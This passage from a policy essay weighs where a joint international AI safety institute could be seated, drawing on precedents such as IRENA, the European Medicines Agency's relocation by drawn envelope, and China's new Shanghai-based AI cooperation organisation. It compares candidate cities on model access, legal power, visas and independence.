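The two losing cities fared differently. Germany signed a host agreement in April 2011, and Bonn's centre became a working part of the agency. There was still no decision on establishing Vienna's office when members met in January 2025, more than fifteen years after the deal, according to IRENA's *Summary Report of the 15th Assembly* (2025). IRENA's *Note on the establishment of the Liaison Office in Vienna* traces the promise to the 2009 meeting and the work programme for 2010, which called for an agreement with Austria. One likely reason is that the agency needed a technology centre, whereas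 its staff could fly to meetings with UN officials. A losing candidate should therefore ask for a function that the institute cannot do without, along with an opening date and a budget.

### The Medicines Agency and the two envelopes

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the European Union, had to leave London because of Brexit. On 22 June 2017 the leaders of the 27 remaining states endorsed a procedure for choosing its new home, according to WiredGov's *European Medicines Agency to be relocated to Amsterdam, the Netherlands* (2017). Nineteen cities applied. In September the European Commission assessed them on criteria including transport links, schools, jobs for spouses and whether the agency could keep working during the move, but it did not rank them.

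Staff had a strong indirect influence. Zee Business reported the agency's warning that many of them might quit if governments chose an unattractive city, which could disrupt healthcare. The warning was reasonable, but it favoured rich western cities over candidates such as Bucharest and Sofia. An AI institute would face the same problem more severely, because its best testers could earn far more at the companies whose models they test.

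Malta, Dublin and Zagreb withdrew, which left sixteen cities. In the first round on 20 November, each government gave three points to its first choice, two to its second and one to its third. In later rounds each government had one vote, and fourteen votes were enough to win.

| | First round, points | Second round, votes | Third round, votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 25 | 12 | 13 |
| Amsterdam | 20 | 9 | 13 |
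| Copenhagen | 20 | 5 | – |

The first-round scores come from Pharma Manufacturing's *Amsterdam Beats Out Milan in EMA HQ Tie-Breaker* and the later ones from Nordic Life Science's *Amsterdam selected as new location for EMA*. Baczynska noted in *Amsterdam to host EU drug agency in lucky-dip thriller* that the Council of the European Union gave no official account of the voting, so these are press figures.

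Milan led in the first two rounds. When Copenhagen dropped out, Amsterdam gained four votes and Milan only one. The result was a tie, possible only because Slovakia, one of the 27 voters, abstained, according to ANSA (2017). Its candidate, Bratislava, had been a favourite before the vote but was eliminated in the first round. The Estonian minister chairing the meeting then drew one of two envelopes, which contained Amsterdam's name. Italy's minister for European affairs, Sandro Gozi, compared the result to losing a final on penalties.

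Drawing lots settled in minutes what might have taken months, and nobody could accuse another government of betraying Milan in the last round. But the draw took no account of the preferences governments had shown in earlier rounds. Milan would have won by 25 to 20 if the rules had broken ties by first-round points, though governments might have cast those points differently under such a rule. One diplomat told Medical Xpress (2017) that his country had studied game theory to prepare for the vote.

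Italy and the city of Milan challenged the choice of Amsterdam in court. Amsterdam's new building was not ready in time, so the agency had to start in temporary offices, and the Italians argued that the Dutch offer was not what governments believed they were voting for. The EU's Court of Justice rejected their case in July 2022. It held that the ministers' vote was a political act it could not review, and that only the law the European Parliament and the Council passed afterwards had fixed the seat. Parliament had complained that the ministers left it out. When the EU needed a seat for its new anti-money-laundering authority, Parliament and the Council held hearings and voted together, choosing Frankfurt in February 2024.

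The agency also had a lease on its old London seat that ran until 2039 without a break clause, at a remaining cost of roughly £500 million. An English court refused to release the agency from the lease in 2019, so it had to find a subtenant.

Milan received nothing for coming second, although governments were also choosing a new seat that evening for the European Banking Authority, which was leaving London too. That seat went to Paris, again by lot. Because governments voted on each agency separately, they could not offer one agency to the runner-up for the other. Several Eastern European governments had bid, but the region got neither agency.

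### What exists in late 2026

Governments have so far built national institutes and linked them in a network. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Not all are represented by separate institutes. The EU takes part through the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, and the United States through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of its standards agency, NIST. India has a safety institute outside the network, and China has an association of laboratories and universities that presents itself as a counterpart.

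The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, in San Diego, its members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference.

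Each government pays for its own institute and its own part in joint work, so the network has no large common budget to divide and no laboratory to locate. Its members compare methods. The AI Security Institute reported that in San Diego they agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but had not yet agreed how. The arrangement costs little, and the coordinator can change without anyone moving. Each institute still answers to its own government, and NIST (2026) stated that CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests in the network. A joint institute with its own staff would be useful mainly where governments do not trust one another's test results.

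Several proposals for a joint body take CERN as their model, but most cover AI research in general and treat safety as one part of it. In 2018 CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, proposed a central hub with large computing facilities, linked to research centres across Europe. In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European-led laboratory for trustworthy AI, open to partners such as Britain, that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Most of that cost would be for computing, and choosing a site would resemble choosing one for a computing cluster. These proposals give much more detail on money and governance than on what a host would owe its partners.

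*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, considers a smaller and more relevant idea, a joint project for safety research alone, modelled on CERN and ITER. It warns that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models, and that companies might refuse it access for security reasons. Both problems depend partly on the seat. If the institute is in San Francisco, researchers there can move between it and a company without leaving the city, and a company will more readily hand over a model to people in a building it has inspected.

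The European Commission took up the CERN comparison, but the institute it started in November 2025, RAISE, is virtual and has €107 million for a pilot phase. RAISE supports the use of AI in science and links existing laboratories, so the Commission did not have to choose a host city.

China has gone further in creating an organisation with a fixed seat. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) counts 16 members in Asia, 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. Kenya belongs to both this organisation and the network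 of institutes. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China ratified the agreement on 6 November. It was the first founding member to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

China proposed the organisation and offered to host it, so there was no contest over the seat, and the agreement names Shanghai. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement in detail and mentions no duties for China as host. A headquarters agreement would normally set these, but members will have to negotiate it after they have accepted the city. No total cost has been published. Members will pay according to the classes that the Universal Postal Union uses for its budget, possibly adjusted for their wealth. This scale does not by itself require the host to pay more. The organisation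 may also accept money from companies and individuals if its Council approves.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Decisions need a consensus or, failing that, two thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is two thirds of all members. With three members, two would form a quorum, and if one of them abstained, the other could decide alone. The danger is temporary, but the first members will adopt the financial rules and settle the leadership.

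The Shanghai organisation mainly provides training, matches countries that need AI with suppliers, and coordinates standards, all for civilian uses only, so it is not a safety institute in the sense used here. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, notes that little is known about how it will work or who will fund it. A seat can matter even for a body that only writes rules. China also bid against Belgium and Chile for the secretariat of the High Seas Treaty, and *From Host to Rule-Shaper?*, an article by India's National Maritime Foundation, examines how far the winner could shape the treaty's early norms. There is little evidence on this. Secretariats answer to their members, but they draft the papers that members discuss.

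### Comparing possible seats

No government has yet opened a competition to host a joint safety institute. The table compares places that could plausibly enter one. Its entries are rough judgements of conditions in late 2026, and a good host agreement could improve several of them.

| | San Francisco area | London | Brussels | Geneva or Singapore | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | best, if companies agree | good, through existing ties | fair | only by special agreement | good for Chinese models, poor for American ones |
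| Host's legal power over developers | potentially the greatest | limited for American companies | strong for models sold in the EU | weak | strong for Chinese companies |
| Visas | risk of refusal for some nationalities | workable | workable | easiest for a mixed staff | workable, but some governments may forbid staff to go |
| Shared security clearance | close allies of the United States | the same group | EU and NATO members | few arrangements | none with Western governments |
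| Independence from the host's own companies | weakest | fair | fairly good | good | weak |

Access to unreleased models matters most for the quality of the tests. Testers who see a model only after its release can warn users but cannot stop the release. The British and American institutes got their access through voluntary agreements with companies, and a company can end its agreement when the results become inconvenient. It can also limit how testers connect to the model and withhold the model's internal workings.

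Legal power would make access more dependable, but an institute does not gain it from its location alone. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. A joint institute in Brussels would have neither power unless the Commission appointed it to do the work. Members could also agree to require companies on their territory to admit the institute's testers. Location would then matter much less, but the agreement would cover most of the leading developers only if the United States joined.

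Visa delays are a minor matter for ITER, which can wait a few months for an engineer, but they could prevent an AI safety institute from testing a model in the two weeks before its release. Even a treaty may not guarantee visas. The United States has been bound since 1947 to admit delegates to the United Nations, yet it refused visas to the Palestinian president and his officials in 2025. A host agreement could set a maximum number of days for issuing each visa and allow the institute to move a meeting at the host's expense if the host misses that deadline.

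Clearance is harder to solve because some tests involve secrets, such as tests of whether a model can help design a biological weapon, and governments clear their own citizens by different rules. Letting the host decide who is trustworthy gives it control over who works on the most important questions, but requiring everyone to be acceptable to all members will leave very few people who qualify. A practical compromise is to let small teams from governments that already share secrets do the sensitive tests, and to give all members the method and the overall result, though members outside those teams would have to take part of the result on trust.

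### Near the developers or away from them

The argument for a seat near the developers is that it makes hiring and access to models easier. Most of the leading American companies are in or around San Francisco, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. An institute in either place can hire people who would not move to a quiet diplomatic city, and its testers can work in a company's secure rooms, so the model need not leave the building. The testers also learn things that are left out of formal reports, such as which safety team has just lost half its members.

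The same closeness could bias the institute's reports. Testers who hope to work for a company may hesitate to embarrass it. A host country that gains taxes and prestige from its companies has reason to prefer mild reports about them, and may welcome harsh ones about their foreign competitors. Even if the reports are unbiased, other governments may suspect bias, and a joint institute exists largely to produce results they will believe.

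A state without a leading AI developer has less to protect, and it can admit staff from countries that the United States or China would turn away. But it has little to bargain with if a company refuses access. It also still wants investment, and companies with research offices in Zurich or Singapore can threaten to close them, so such a state is only relatively neutral.

A simple calculation shows what the choice turns on. Let *a* be the share of important models that the institute can test before release, and *t* the share of member governments that accept its findings. The product *at* is a rough measure of its use. Suppose a seat near the developers gives *a* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.5, while a neutral seat gives 0.6 and 0.9. Then

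near the developers: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

neutral seat: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

The neutral seat is better here, but it would be worse if it could test fewer than half of the models. The figures are invented, but they suggest why a small group of close allies might choose differently from a global institute. Allies already trust one another's results fairly well, so *t* is high wherever the institute is located, and the choice depends on access.

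An institute could keep its headquarters in a neutral state and put a testing office near the developers. If this raised *a* to 0.9 and lowered *t* only to 0.8, the product would be 0.72, well above the product for either single seat. The split would work only if the headquarters appointed the testers, rotated them every few years and published the results itself.

### One seat, several, or a seat for a term

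A single seat is the simplest to run. Colleagues who test, study and report on the same model can talk every day, and there is only one set of secure rooms to protect. Because hosting brings influence, the losing candidates need to be compensated with influence too. They could nominate the first director or chair the committee that decides which models to test. Reserved staff posts would help less, since Japan did not fill most of those it was promised at ITER. The members should also limit the host's share of the running budget, perhaps to a quarter, and let it put any further contributions towards the building.

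Dividing the functions among hosts suits an institute much better than it suits a reactor. One city could have the council and secretariat, a second the testing office, and a third the training of evaluators from countries that have no institute of their own. Each host's function is its compensation, so little money needs to change hands. IRENA had to plan a separate agreement with each of its three host countries, according to its *Report of the Chair of the Headquarters Agreement Working Group* (2010). An AI institute would have to do the same. It could avoid repeating IRENA's experience with Vienna by making the agreements take effect together, so that the headquarters cannot formally open until the other offices have a budget and a lease.

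Too many offices would weaken the institute, because good evaluators are scarce. If it splits 200 of them among three offices, each office may lack someone who knows biology well enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous. Members could keep all the technical testers together and divide only administration, training and outreach, but candidates would then compete for the testing office much as they would for a single seat.

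With a fixed-term seat, members choose a host for perhaps ten years and then hold a new competition or move to the runner-up. The host has reason to behave well throughout, because the members can leave without proving that it broke its promises. The Medicines Agency moved with just over sixteen months to prepare.

However, moving costs money. If new secure rooms cost €25 million and 75 of 300 employees leave rather than move, at €100,000 each to replace, the total is €32.5 million, or about 3 percent of the institute's budget over ten years. The loss of experience could be much more serious than the expense, especially if the move falls in the months before an important release. The lease should end when the term does, unlike the agency's lease.

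If the runner-up is certain to host next, its later turn is most of its compensation. Suppose a ten-year turn is worth €100 million to either government. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a turn that starts in ten years is worth

€100 million / 1.03¹⁰ = €74 million

today. A payment of €13 million from the first host to the second would leave each with €87 million. The runner-up should probably ask for more than that. Nobody knows whether the institute will still matter in ten years, or where the leading developers will be, and Europe's promise to support a Japanese demonstration reactor lost most of its value while Japan waited. A small office that opens in the runner-up's country in the first year would be safer, and it would make the later move easier because some of the staff would already be there.
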